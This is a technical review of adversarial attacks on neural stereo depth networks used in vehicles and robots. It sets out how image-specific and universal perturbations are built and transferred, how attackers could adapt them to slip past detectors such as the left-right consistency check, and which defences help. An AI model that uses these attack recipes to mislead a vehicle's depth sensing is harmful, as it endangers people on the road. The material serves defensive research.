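# Detecting adversarial perturbations in learned stereo depth estimation

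## How stereo networks measure depth, and what it means to detect an attack

Stereo depth estimation uses two photographs, taken at the same moment by cameras a known distance apart, to estimate the distance to everything in a scene. A near object shifts more between the two views than a distant one, and the size of the shift gives its distance. Self-driving cars, robots and augmented-reality devices use the technique. Researchers designed stereo algorithms by hand for about twenty-five years before neural networks trained end to end became the usual approach in the late 2010s (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024, *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties*).

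Using networks for stereo introduced a vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input designed to make a network's output badly wrong while a person looking at the image notices little or nothing. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) showed in *Stereopagnosia* that such perturbations exist for stereo networks. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, then built a single fixed pair of perturbation images that misleads several networks on most scenes.

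No published detector appears to have been designed for these fixed pairs and tested on them. Related work offers ordinary checks for bad stereo matches and methods from image classification. How well any of these could work depends on where an attack enters the stereo calculation and what evidence it leaves in the images.

### From two images to a distance

Before any matching, software warps the two images so that matching points lie on the same row. The result is a rectified stereo pair, and the search for a match now runs along one row instead of over the whole image. In the notation of *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Depth Estimation* (2020), pixel (i, j) of the left image matches pixel (i, j − d) of the right one. The number d is the disparity, the horizontal distance in pixels between matching points. Depth follows from it directly:

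Z = f · B / d

Here Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels and B the separation of the cameras.

Tosi and colleagues describe HR-VS, a synthetic driving dataset with realistic dimensions. Its cameras are 0.54 metres apart, and its disparities range from 9.66 pixels for a point 200 metres away to 768 pixels for one at 2.52 metres. This implies a focal length of about 3,580 pixels, so an object with a disparity of 50 pixels is about 39 metres away. An error that adds 3 pixels to the disparity changes the estimate for the nearest point by about a centimetre, but reduces the estimate for the farthest from 200 metres to about 153. For a given error in pixels, the error in metres grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a modest change to small disparities can greatly change the estimated depth of a distant scene.

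### The stages of a stereo network

*Image-Coupled Volume Propagation for Stereo Matching* (2023) divides its network into feature extraction, cost volume construction, cost aggregation and disparity regression. Most stereo networks from the past decade follow this general structure.

The feature extractor is a convolutional network that turns the neighbourhood of each pixel into a vector. It applies the same weights to the left and right images, so a patch of brickwork produces similar vectors in both.

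The cost volume is a table of how well the two views match at each pixel for each candidate disparity. Some networks fill it with the correlation (the dot product) of the left vector and the shifted right vector, which gives one number per entry. Others stack the two vectors and leave later layers to learn how to compare them. Most of the evidence on attacks comes from three networks that differ in this step. AANet uses correlation, PSMNet stacks the vectors without any explicit comparison, and DeepPruner resembles PSMNet but adds an explicit search for matching patches. Wong and colleagues found PSMNet the easiest to mislead and AANet the hardest.

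Raw matching scores are noisy, so aggregation smooths them with further convolutions across the image, and often across disparities too. A pixel with weak evidence of its own is then assigned a disparity based on its surroundings. The network learns during training which disparities are plausible given those surroundings.

In the last stage many networks compute a weighted average known as the soft argmin. If c(d) is the cost of disparity d at some pixel, the output is

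d̂ = Σ d · softmax(−c(d))

where the softmax turns the costs into weights that sum to one. The average permits fractions of a pixel, but it has an awkward property. If half the weight sits at 10 pixels and half at 50, the output is 30, a disparity for which the table holds no evidence at all. An attacker need not build a convincing false match; it can be enough to spread the weight.

Newer designs refine an estimate in steps. RAFT-Stereo, which Tosi and colleagues call a game-changer, starts with a disparity of zero everywhere. It then repeatedly looks up the matching scores near the current estimate and uses a small recurrent unit to compute a correction. That unit also receives "context" features from the left image alone, which gives a single view a second way to influence the result.

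Newer stereo networks rely more on what can be learned from a single image. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025) feeds its extractor features from DepthAnythingV2, a network that estimates depth from one photograph. The paper shows that this helps where matching alone struggles, such as on an unevenly lit lamp or the dark sound hole of a guitar. *PromptStereo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its refinement step from the decoder of such a single-image network. These additions increase computing time, as *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) notes, which matters for a vehicle that needs an answer several times a second. Wong and Berger and their colleagues ran their attacks on PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet, which all predate these changes, so the newer networks may be more or less vulnerable than the reported figures suggest.

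### What the images settle and what training fills in

A single photograph does not determine depth, since infinitely many scenes could have produced it, but two photographs often do. Wong and colleagues list the conditions: the surface looks equally bright from both cameras, it is locally smooth, the lighting is constant, both cameras see the point, and the surface has enough texture to make the point distinctive. When all of these conditions hold, the two images alone determine disparity, so no training is needed.

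Matching cannot determine disparity everywhere. A point hidden from one camera has no match in that camera's view, while a point on a blank wall has too many. If a row of wall pixels all have brightness 200 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the difference between the two views stays zero however far one is shifted against the other, so every disparity fits equally well. In a textured row with brightnesses 20, 90, 40 and 160, shifting one place too far produces differences of 70, 50 and 120. In sky, on blank walls and in occluded strips beside foreground objects, the network has to supply a disparity from what it learned on other scenes.

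A detector that relies only on the images also works better on textured surfaces than on blank ones. The photometric residual is the difference in colour between two pixels matched by the estimated disparity. If an attack assigns a false disparity to a textured surface, the residual there is usually large, which reveals the error. A false disparity on a blank wall leaves a residual near zero because the images contain no information that would contradict it.

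### Perturbations and the damage they do

An additive perturbation is a pair of images, v_L and v_R, that the attacker adds to the left and right views. Its size, epsilon, is the largest change allowed to any colour value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Wong and colleagues tried sizes from 0.002 to 0.02, which is about half a level to 5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change as small as half a level.

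Each view changes by at most epsilon, so the difference between a left pixel and a right pixel changes by at most twice epsilon, or about 10 levels at the largest size tested. In the textured row above, the mismatches of 70, 50 and 120 would remain large. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it applies only to raw pixels. A network compares feature vectors, which can change much more.

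The harm depends on the perturbation's pattern, not just its size. Random noise within the same limits left the error of all three networks roughly constant in both sets of experiments. A detector that only measured how noisy an image is would therefore also flag images with harmless noise.

Perturbations also differ in how many images they work on. An image-specific perturbation is optimised for one stereo pair; the iterative methods of Wong and colleagues took about 29 seconds per pair, far too slow for live video. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that misleads a network on most images to which it is added. The idea comes from image classification, where *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that a pattern computed for VGG-19 fooled every other tested architecture on more than 53% of images. A stereoscopic universal perturbation (SUP) has one such pattern for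 each view. Berger and colleagues needed between 5.5 and 12 hours to compute the two patterns, depending on the network, and after that the attacker only has to add them to the images. Because the same patterns recur in every frame, a defender can accumulate evidence over time, but the attacker can also spend days tuning them offline against a known defence.

Stereo research commonly uses two measures of damage. The end-point error is the average absolute disparity error, in pixels. The D1 error is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. An error of 4 pixels therefore counts if the true disparity is 20 pixels, but not if it is 100.

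D1 error and end-point error can disagree sharply. If every disparity in an image is 2.5 pixels too large, the D1 error is zero, although in the HR-VS geometry a point 200 metres away would appear at about 159 metres. If one pixel in a hundred is wrong by 100 pixels and the rest are perfect, the end-point error is only 1 pixel. D1 also counts a 6-pixel error the same as a 60-pixel error. The attack papers shrank their test images from 376 × 1240 to 256 × 640 pixels, so their 3-pixel threshold corresponds to nearly 6 pixels at full width.

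Berger and colleagues attacked AANet with a universal pair of perturbations and measured D1 error by type of object on KITTI 2015, a set of real driving scenes. The error reached 72.96% on sky and 58.52% on vegetation, compared with 16.82% on cars and 14.19% on trucks. They conjecture that uniform regions are affected most because matching provides little information there and the perturbation corrupts how the network has learned to fill in depth. The results support this, with two reservations. KITTI's ground truth comes from a laser scanner, which gets no echo from open sky, so the sky figure is probably based on fairly few pixels. Vegetation also isn't uniform, though its repeated texture likewise leaves several matches that look equally good.

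Textured regions can be attacked too. Wong and colleagues found that weak perturbations mostly damaged estimates in sky and other uniform areas, but stronger, iteratively optimised ones also altered estimates in textured regions and raised D1 error on PSMNet and DeepPruner to 100%. Detection is more promising in textured regions, because the image pair there is still inconsistent with the network's wrong estimates.

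### What counts as detection

Detection can refer to several aims that call for different tests. A frame detector decides whether a stereo pair as a whole has been attacked. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the usual consequence in classification, where the system refuses to label a suspect input, but a moving car can hardly go without depth estimates for long. A pixel detector marks the parts of the depth map that should not be trusted and leaves the rest in use, which suits a planner that needs only the road ahead. It may well flag ordinary bad matches along with attacks, which is acceptable for planning because those depths are unreliable too. A certificate raises no alarm, but it gives a proven limit on how far any perturbation up to a stated size can move the output, and so bounds the harm if an attack occurs.

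Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that are flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

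That area can overstate how useful a detector is, because only the part of the curve with very few false alarms matters in practice. At 10 frames a second, a stereo camera produces 36,000 image pairs an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. If an attack lasts ten seconds in that hour and the detector catches 90% of its 100 frames, only 90 of about 450 alarms are true, and four in five are false. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

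Requiring several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and something that triggers the detector once, such as a wet road or a glass façade, tends to trigger it again.

The standard test sets cannot measure such rates. The KITTI 2015 validation split has 40 stereo pairs, so a detector that raised no false alarms on it could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Pixel detectors have far more samples, but the samples within one image are not independent. Their rates are also not comparable to those of frame detectors, because a 1% pixel rate on a 256 × 640 image means about 1,600 wrongly flagged pixels in every frame.

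### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors for image classifiers, keep two kinds of knowledge apart. One concerns the network under attack and gives the familiar labels white-box (everything known), grey-box and black-box. The other concerns the detector, and here the attacker may be:

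- unaware, designing the perturbation against the network alone;
- partly informed, knowing what type of detector is in use but not its exact design or training data, and having to build an approximation;
- fully informed, knowing the detector in detail and designing the perturbation to mislead both it and the network. This is the adaptive attacker.

The two scales are independent. Someone who makes a universal pair on AANet and uses it against DeepPruner knows little about the victim network and may know nothing about any detector. Labels also vary between papers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses "limited knowledge" only for an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, which Aldahdooh and colleagues would call zero knowledge. A reader who takes "limited knowledge" literally will think the detector passed a harder test than it did.

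An adaptive attacker maximises the depth error minus λ times the detector's score, adjusting λ until the detector no longer flags the attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Carlini and a co-author used new objectives of this sort to break all ten classification detectors they examined. There is no obvious reason why the same method would fail against detectors for stereo networks, which predict disparities instead of labels.

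To avoid detection, though, the attacker may have to settle for a smaller depth error, or for errors confined to sky and blank walls. A stereo test ought to measure how much this limits the attack, which the detection rate alone does not show. *A Few Large Shifts* scores its detector by the share of inputs on which the attack both changes the label and escapes detection. The stereo counterpart would be the share of frames, or of pixels, whose depth is badly wrong and which still pass the check.

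## One pair of perturbation images that misleads several stereo networks

Making a universal pair is harder than making a perturbation for one scene, because the same change of a few colour levels has to mislead the network in every scene. The image-specific attacks of Wong and colleagues are the natural baseline, since they show how much harm a perturbation of a given size can do when the attacker has the exact images.

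### Attacks on a single stereo pair

The simplest of these attacks is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker runs the network on the pair, computes the loss (the disparity error that training minimises) and works out, for each colour value in each image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every value then moves by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

v = ε · sign(∇ℓ)

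Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. One such step took 0.87 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At ε = 0.02 on KITTI 2015, the step raised the D1 error of AANet from 1.33% to 42.09%, that of DeepPruner from 1.15% to 59.86%, and that of PSMNet from 3.27% to 97.33%. At ε = 0.002, PSMNet's error still reached 38.11%, while the errors of AANet and DeepPruner stayed near 4% and 6%.

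Repeating the step 40 times added about 29 seconds of computing time per pair and brought AANet to about 87% and the other two networks to 100%. The repeated version also changed the images less. On PSMNet, it did more harm than the single step with less than half the total change in colour. The damage depends on the direction of each small change, so random noise of the same size is harmless. Mildly blurring the attacked images with a 3 × 3 filter did not remove the perturbation, and Wong and colleagues found that the errors grew.

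An attacker can mislead a stereo network by perturbing the image from only one camera. A single-step perturbation of the left image raised PSMNet's error to 96.98%, and repeated steps on one image raised the error of both PSMNet and DeepPruner above 90%.

The repeated attack is strong but transfers poorly to other networks, because it fits the one it was made on. Perturbations made for PSMNet raised AANet's error only to 8.46%. Using the smallest perturbation size, Wong and colleagues also added perturbations made for one video frame to the next frame. Damage persisted in the sky and some vegetation but vanished where motion had brought new structures into view. They judged these results by eye, without true depths for the second frame, and did not expect the effect to carry over to a different scene.

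### Building one pair for every scene

Berger and colleagues removed this dependence on the scene by collecting small contributions from many stereo pairs. Their procedure starts with two blank perturbation images and passes once through about 47,000 pairs from the KITTI driving recordings. For each pair it computes the gradient of the loss with the current perturbation in place, then updates the left and right patterns separately:

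v ← clip_ε( v + clip_α( g ) )

The gradient is g, and clip_a limits every value to the range from −a to a. The inner clip limits each scene's contribution to α, and the outer clip keeps the running total within ε. The tested values of α ranged from 0.00005 to 0.0008, so even with the largest step a colour value needs at least 25 stereo pairs to reach the limit of 0.02. The changes that remain after the pass are those that increased the network's error in scene after scene.

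The attacker doesn't need true depths to make the perturbations. Berger and colleagues measured the loss against the disparity that the network itself computes from the clean pair. The outputs for the clean and perturbed pairs are identical at the start and give no gradient, so they added a little random noise to the reference disparities. A smaller set of images may also be enough. With 21% of the recordings, or roughly 10,000 pairs, the perturbations for AANet and PSMNet remained effective, though those for DeepPruner weakened sooner.

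A perturbation optimised over the whole image picks up the layout of KITTI scenes, which nearly always have road at the bottom and sky at the top. The full-size pattern for PSMNet even contains a visible road. To avoid this, Berger and colleagues optimised a tile of 64 × 64 pixels and repeated it across the image, 4 times down and 10 times across at the resolution they used. They averaged the gradient over all 40 positions, so the tile had to work on sky, road and parked cars. The tile also has fewer values to fit, about 25,000 for the two views instead of 983,000.

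The gain from tiling appears on unfamiliar scenes. FlyingThings3D is a synthetic test set of random objects floating in space, unlike the street scenes in KITTI. Under perturbations made for AANet on KITTI, AANet's D1 error on FlyingThings3D was 46.14% for the 64-pixel tile, 40.84% for a 128-pixel tile and 36.09% for the full-size pattern. The three patterns ranked in the same order on DeepPruner and PSMNet. On KITTI, the 128-pixel tile did marginally better than the 64-pixel tile, and tiles of 16 and 32 pixels did worst. An attacker who knows what kind of scene a camera will see therefore has some reason to prefer a larger tile, which matters for any detector tuned to a period of 64 pixels.

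### How far the damage carries

The table gives D1 errors on the KITTI 2015 validation pairs at ε = 0.02. The image-specific column comes from Wong and colleagues, and the others come from Berger and colleagues. The two papers' error rates on clean images differ by up to a percentage point.

| Network | No attack | Image-specific, one step | SUP made for this network | SUP made for AANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
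| AANet | 1.47% | 42.09% | 48.43% | 48.43% |
| DeepPruner | 1.28% | 59.86% | 52.74% | 52.66% |
| PSMNet | 4.25% | 97.33% | 87.72% | 61.66% |

Berger and colleagues write that their universal pairs beat the one-step image-specific attack at larger sizes. In these figures, that is true for AANet, but the one-step attack did more harm on DeepPruner and PSMNet. Even so, a fixed pattern does most of the harm of the one-step attack without any knowledge of the scene. The repeated image-specific attack does much more harm than the universal pairs on all three networks.

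The errors depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. At ε = 0.005, just over one level on the 0-to-255 scale, they were 7.62% for AANet, 8.90% for DeepPruner and 28.97% for PSMNet. At 0.002 the effect was negligible. To be useful against these attacks, a certificate would have to cover changes of roughly one to five levels.

The last column is more worrying for a defender who keeps the network secret, because the pair made for AANet harmed DeepPruner as much as DeepPruner's own pair did. The pair made for DeepPruner transferred less well to AANet, and the image-specific attacks on KITTI 2015 mostly followed the same pattern. Wong and colleagues suggest that AANet's perturbations target two-dimensional convolutions, which all three networks contain, whereas perturbations for the other two partly target three-dimensional convolutions, which AANet lacks.

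The pairs made on KITTI were also tested on networks with the same designs but different weights, trained on the synthetic scenes of FlyingThings3D. Pairs made for the matching design raised the end-point error from 1.30 to 9.47 pixels for AANet, from 1.25 to 14.77 for DeepPruner and from 1.27 to 18.88 for PSMNet. The effect was smaller when the design also differed. The pair made for AANet produced errors of 6.60 pixels on DeepPruner and 6.86 on PSMNet, between a third and a half of the errors from the pairs made for those designs.

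All of these experiments added the perturbation digitally, to images already rectified and shrunk. Berger and colleagues suggest that an attacker could implement a SUP as a filter over a camera lens, but they did not build one. Rectification and resizing would both distort the pattern before it reached the network, and the sensor would add noise. A later section describes printed patches, which raise related difficulties and have been tried in practice.

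### The traces a detector might use

#### A scene that comes too close

On clean KITTI pairs, the most common disparity was about 2 pixels. Adding the SUP made for AANet moved this peak to about 50 pixels for all three networks, and PSMNet showed a second peak near 110 pixels. The SUPs made for DeepPruner and PSMNet also produced peaks near 40 and 60 pixels.

Converting these values to metres requires the focal length and camera separation, which for KITTI are commonly taken to be about 720 pixels at full width and about 0.54 metres. Shrinking the images from 1,240 to 640 pixels wide reduces the focal length to about 372 pixels, so depth in metres is roughly 200 divided by the disparity. If Berger and colleagues plotted disparities at the reduced width, the typical estimate jumps from about 100 metres to about 4, and the second PSMNet peak lies at 1.8 metres. If they rescaled the disparities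 to full width first, the typical estimate jumps from about 194 metres to about 8.

Berger and colleagues guess that this bias comes from the dataset but don't explain it further. Part of it arises because disparity can't fall below zero. A point with a true disparity of 2 pixels can lose at most 2, which is too little to count as a D1 error, but it can gain 50 or 100. An attack that only maximizes error will therefore make distant regions appear closer. The resulting danger is more that a car brakes for no reason than that it drives into an obstacle. An attacker who wanted to hide obstacles would have to target small disparities explicitly, and the attack would then not show this bias.

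The published SUPs leave a strong trace. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres between frames at 10 frames a second, so a background that moves from 100 metres to 4 in a single frame is physically impossible. But a filter already on the lens when the car starts would produce no jump. The detector would then have to distinguish an attack from a scene that really is close everywhere, such as a parking garage.

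#### Large surfaces go wrong and small objects hold

The supplement of Berger and colleagues extends the breakdown of errors by object type from AANet to all three networks and all three pairs. Buildings, vegetation, sky and road were consistently the most affected, and cars, people, poles and traffic signs the least.

Errors on the road matter more to a vehicle than errors in the sky. They can also be detected without reference depth, because they contradict the estimated depth of objects standing on the road. If a car is 20 metres away, the road under its wheels is also about 20 metres away. A network that puts the car at 20 metres and the road beneath it at 4 metres must be wrong about at least one of them. It is unknown how often a SUP produces this contradiction, because the published figures are averages over whole classes.

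Image-specific attacks are harder for a detector of this kind to catch. Wong and colleagues found that even when D1 error reached 100%, cars and people kept recognisable outlines in the depth map but appeared at the wrong distance. A detector that checks whether outlines look sensible could miss such an attack.

#### Matching points stop looking alike

A perturbation of 5 levels is small in the image, but its effect grows inside the network. Berger and colleagues compared AANet's features for clean and perturbed images layer by layer and found that the correlation between them fell from 1 to 0.76. Stereo matching could still work if both views changed in the same way, because true matches would still resemble each other. Their comparison of left and right features at truly matching points is therefore more important. These features correlated well on clean images, but with the SUP added they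 grew steadily less alike through the layers.

*Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack that uses image-specific perturbations designed to make the features of matching points less similar. Their average similarity fell from 0.793 to 0.712 in AANet, from 0.715 to 0.563 in DeepPruner, and from 0.759 to 0.539 in CREStereo, a newer network that refines its estimate from coarse to fine.

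A deployed detector cannot repeat these measurements, because both groups located the matching points with the true disparity or with the estimate from clean images, and a car under attack has neither. It has only the attacked network's output disparity, which the network tends to select because the features match there. Similarity at the output match could therefore look normal even when similarity at the true match has dropped sharply. The photometric residual at the output match avoids this problem on textured surfaces. The next section covers whether disparities computed separately for the left and right views also disagree under attack.

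The averages also don't show how much similarity varies among ordinary images. If wet roads and night scenes lower similarity as much as an attack does, a drop in similarity can't distinguish an attack from those conditions.

#### The pattern repeats

The tile recurs 40 times in every image and in every frame. Even without knowing the pattern, a defender could exploit this by cutting the image into 64-pixel squares and averaging them. The scene differs from square to square, so it tends to cancel out, while the perturbation remains.

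As a rough estimate, suppose the scene's brightness at a given position in the square varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Averaging 40 independent squares reduces this to about 8 levels, still more than the perturbation's maximum of 5. Averaging over 100 unrelated frames as well reduces it to under 1 level, and the tile should then stand out. Neighbouring frames from a real camera are closely related, so the recording would have to be longer, and permanent features such as dirt on the lens would also survive the averaging. An attacker could alternate between several tiles or shift the tile from frame to frame. Nobody appears to have tested either the detector or these countermeasures.

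The repetition may also explain the second peak in PSMNet's disparities. Because the pattern repeats every 64 pixels, matches whose disparities differ by 64 pixels combine the same left and right perturbation values. If the pattern favours a false match at 50 pixels, it should therefore also favour one at 114, close to the observed peak near 110. This is an inference from the published numbers, and measuring the disparities under a 128-pixel tile, which should not produce a second peak there, would test it.

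### Retraining against known perturbations

To defend against the attack, Berger and colleagues continued training each network on KITTI 2015, adding one of that network's own SUPs to the images half of the time. Against the known pair at ε = 0.02, AANet's error fell from 48.43% to 3.62%, DeepPruner's from 52.74% to 2.83% and PSMNet's from 87.72% to 2.96%. PSMNet's new error is lower than the original network's 4.25% on clean images, so some of the improvement probably comes from the additional training on the shrunken images.

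They then made new SUPs for the retrained networks. Errors rose to 25.54% for AANet, 31.54% for DeepPruner and 35.75% for PSMNet. Retraining had protected the networks against particular patterns more than against universal perturbations in general. PSMNet also had an error of 31.54% under the pair made for the original AANet, which had not been used in its training.

Training on image-specific perturbations generalised better. When Wong and colleagues retrained PSMNet on one-step perturbations at ε = 0.02, a new attack of the same kind reached 13.84%. The attacks differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a network retrained on SUPs is trained on only four patterns, one for each size, and can memorise them, while image-specific perturbations change with each training pair. A detector trained on a handful of known SUPs could memorise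 them too.

Making a new SUP takes less computation than retraining a network to resist one. Retraining took 9 to 11 hours on four graphics cards, and up to a week on an ordinary workstation, according to Berger and colleagues. Making a new SUP took at most 12 hours on one card, but the attacker needs the retrained network, or something close to it, to make a pair this effective.

### Explicit matching and deformable convolutions

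Changing the network's design gave almost as much protection. The two networks that match explicitly, DeepPruner and AANet, are much harder to mislead than PSMNet, and AANet also uses deformable convolutions. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution combines nine neighbouring positions on a fixed grid. A deformable one first computes a small offset for each position from the features themselves, so it can sample within an object instead of across its edge:

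y(p) = Σ w(pₙ) · x(p + pₙ + Δpₙ)

Setting all the offsets Δpₙ to zero gives the ordinary convolution. Berger and colleagues suspected that the offsets also let a network sample around the perturbation. In AANet, the correlation between matching features recovers somewhat between layers 20 and 30, where the deformable convolutions are.

To test the idea they trained modified versions of PSMNet and made a new SUP for each one:

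| Version of PSMNet | D1 error under its own new SUP, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.72% |
| 6 deformable convolutions | 66.10% |
| 25 deformable convolutions | 52.10% |
| 25 deformable convolutions and explicit matching | 39.47% |
| Original, retrained on SUPs | 35.75% |
| 25 deformable convolutions, explicit matching, retrained on SUPs | 33.85% |

The improvement is large, and the better designs also handled ordinary blur and noise better. But the benefits of better design and retraining are not additive. Retraining the best design lowered its error by less than 6 points, and a third of the pixels were still badly wrong. Removing the deformable convolutions from AANet raised its error only from 48.43% to 54.32%, so they explain a small part of that network's resistance. Each figure comes from a single trained network, and differences of a few points could change with another training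 run.

More robust network designs reduce the harm from an attack, but they may also make it harder to detect. An attack that corrupts 35% of pixels leaves weaker traces than one that corrupts 88%, and the remaining errors may well lie in blank regions.

### Newer networks

PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet date from 2018 to 2020. A limited search found no test of a universal pair of full-image perturbations on RAFT-Stereo, CREStereo or foundation models such as FoundationStereo. The closest evidence comes from other attacks on newer networks and from a related task.

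One experiment did use SUPs against RAFT-Stereo, but only as a patch. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) pasted the pattern of Berger and colleagues into KITTI scenes as a baseline for their own printed patch. The pattern's D1 error was 5.79% on RAFT-Stereo and 4.58% on STTR, a transformer network. These results are little guide to how a SUP that covers both images would perform, because the pasted pattern was almost as weak on the old networks, at 6.23% on PSMNet and 6.79% on AANet. Xing and colleagues also redefined D1 to count only patch pixels that the network places much too far away, whereas SUPs usually bring the scene closer. The end-point errors, which count mistakes in both directions, were small too, at 3.58 pixels on RAFT-Stereo and 5.28 on PSMNet. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair to a pattern designed for whole images. *Pixel-Optimization-Free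 Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also studies patches.

The only results for CREStereo are for image-specific perturbations. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on KITTI 2015, a standard one-step attack raised CREStereo's D1 error from 2.92% to 7.80%, while AANet's error under the same attack reached 34.36%. They suggest that CREStereo's coarse-to-fine refinement weakens the perturbation. Their strongest iterative attack still raised its error to 93.68%.

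A transfer test in the same work is closer to the conditions a SUP would face. Wang and colleagues made perturbations with an image classifier, without using any stereo network, and added them to the stereo pairs. AANet's error rose about sixfold, from 1.11% to nearly 7%, while CREStereo's less than doubled, to about 5%. If this pattern holds for universal perturbations, pairs made on the old networks would affect CREStereo relatively little, and a proper test of its robustness would need a pair made on CREStereo itself.

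The standard benchmark, *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), does not fill the gap because all five of its adversarial attacks are image-specific. It provides them for STTR, a lighter version of STTR and two older convolutional networks. In its tests on FlyingThings3D, heavy random noise raised average errors to as much as 100 pixels, so the finding that random noise is harmless holds only for noise as faint as the perturbations discussed here.

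*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports that imperceptible universal perturbations lack the severe effect of image-specific ones, which gives some reason to expect the same in stereo. The finding may not carry over, because optical flow networks match successive video frames and search in two dimensions, while stereo networks match left and right views and search in only one. The SUP results on PSMNet also show that a stereo network can be badly vulnerable to a fixed pattern.

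A perturbation could also affect the newer designs through RAFT-Stereo's context features or FoundationStereo's single-image features, even where matching still works. Berger and colleagues released their code, so testing this would take little work, though larger networks would need more computing time.

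## Checking that the left and right views agree

Two checks need only the image pair and the stereo network already running on the vehicle. The left-right check computes a disparity map for each view and compares the two maps. The photometric check compares the colours of each pair of pixels that a disparity map matches. Stereo engineers have long used both to find ordinary matching errors. No published study appears to have measured how well either detects a SUP, so the case for using them is inferred from how SUPs are built and how they affect a network.

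### Two disparity maps for one scene

The left-right check has four steps:

1. Compute the disparity map d_L for the left image and the map d_R for the right image.
2. For a left pixel (i, j), go to its declared match in the right image, at (i, j − d_L).
3. Read the value of d_R there.
4. Flag the left pixel if the two disparities differ by more than a tolerance, typically about 1 pixel.

Suppose a left pixel in column 300 has an estimated disparity of 12, which matches it to column 288 of the right image. If the right map gives 12.3 there, the pixel passes the check. If the right map gives 47, column 288 matches column 335 of the left image, 35 columns from the original pixel. In that case, either at least one map is wrong or a nearer object hides the point from the right camera.

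Most stereo networks output only a left map, but the same network can produce a right one. The defender mirrors both images, gives the network the mirrored right image as its left input and the mirrored left image as its right input, and mirrors the output back. Mirroring is needed because a right pixel in column k matches a left pixel in column k + d, which lies to the right, where the network doesn't search. In an image W pixels wide, mirroring moves column k to W − 1 − k and column k + d to W − 1 − k − d, so the match is then d columns to the left. The second run doubles the computing time, but a SUP fixed to a camera is present in every frame, so checking one frame in ten would still examine it every second at 10 frames a second.

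If the two maps disagree about a point that both cameras see, at least one map is wrong. But the maps can also agree when both are wrong. For example, if both maps have a disparity of 50 everywhere, column 300 in the left view matches column 250 in the right view, which matches column 300 in the left, so every pixel with a match inside the frame passes the check.

Strong attacks can produce maps almost that flat. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a repeated attack gave DeepPruner a mean absolute error of 179.13 pixels and a root mean square error of 179.38. The two measures can be that close only if nearly every pixel is wrong by about the same amount. The network probably predicted disparities near the top of its search range across the whole image, and a mirrored run that did the same would agree with it.

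Counting the matches that fall outside the frame would expose such a map. A disparity of 180 in column 100 puts the match 80 columns beyond the left edge of the right image. SUPs cause a smaller shift, but the count could still help. In an image 640 pixels wide, a uniform disparity of 50 puts the matches for 8% of the columns outside the frame, compared with 0.3% for a disparity of 2. A car passing close on the left would also raise the count.

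### Whether a SUP survives mirroring

In the normal run, the network receives the left image plus v_L and the right image plus v_R. In the mirrored run, its left input contains the mirrored v_R and its right input contains the mirrored v_L. Berger and colleagues optimised their patterns for the normal order. A search found no test of the mirrored order.

If the mirrored pair is harmless, the left-right check becomes a powerful detector. The right map would be nearly correct, and almost every pixel that the SUP had corrupted would disagree with it, on blank sky as well as on textured surfaces. The mirrored pair may be harmless because the attacker never optimised the mirrored pattern, the damage depends on the exact direction of each small change, and a network's filters are not generally symmetric.

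However, SUPs transfer well between networks. Pairs made on KITTI still raised the end-point error by a factor of 7 to 15 on networks with the same design but different weights. Running a network on mirrored, swapped images is equivalent to running a second network of the same design with mirrored filters and exchanged inputs. Mirroring the filters probably changes a network more than retraining it does, so these results suggest only that SUPs would still do some harm in the mirrored run.

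Even then, the check would fail only if the two wrong maps agreed, and that depends on how a SUP misleads the network. The two patterns may create a false match. For example, if v_L at column j resembles v_R at column j − 50, the network may match them and report a disparity of 50. Mirroring and swapping the images preserves this relation, just as it preserves real matches, so the mirrored run would also report 50. Alternatively, the patterns may only make true matches look different to the network, in which case nothing would make the two runs produce the same wrong answer.

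The published results fit both explanations. The shared peak near 50 pixels that Berger and colleagues observed under AANet's pair favours the false-match explanation. The loss of similarity at true matches would occur under either explanation.

The false disparities in the two maps can peak at the same value without matching at each pixel. If they scatter around 50 in each map with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, independently of the other map, only about 11% of the wrong pixels would agree to within 1 pixel. Testing this would take two runs on each of the 40 KITTI validation pairs. The useful results would be the D1 error in the mirrored order and the share of badly wrong pixels that pass the check.

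An attacker who knows about the check can prepare for it. The direct method is to compute the gradient in both orders for every training pair and add the two, which would roughly double the 5.5 to 12 hours of optimisation. A shortcut is to require v_R to be the mirror image of v_L, so that mirroring and swapping reproduce the same perturbation pair. The network then receives the original SUP on a mirrored street, where it should still work because a universal pair is supposed to work on most streets. The constraint halves the number of free values in a 64-pixel tile pair to about 12,000. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would weaken the attack.

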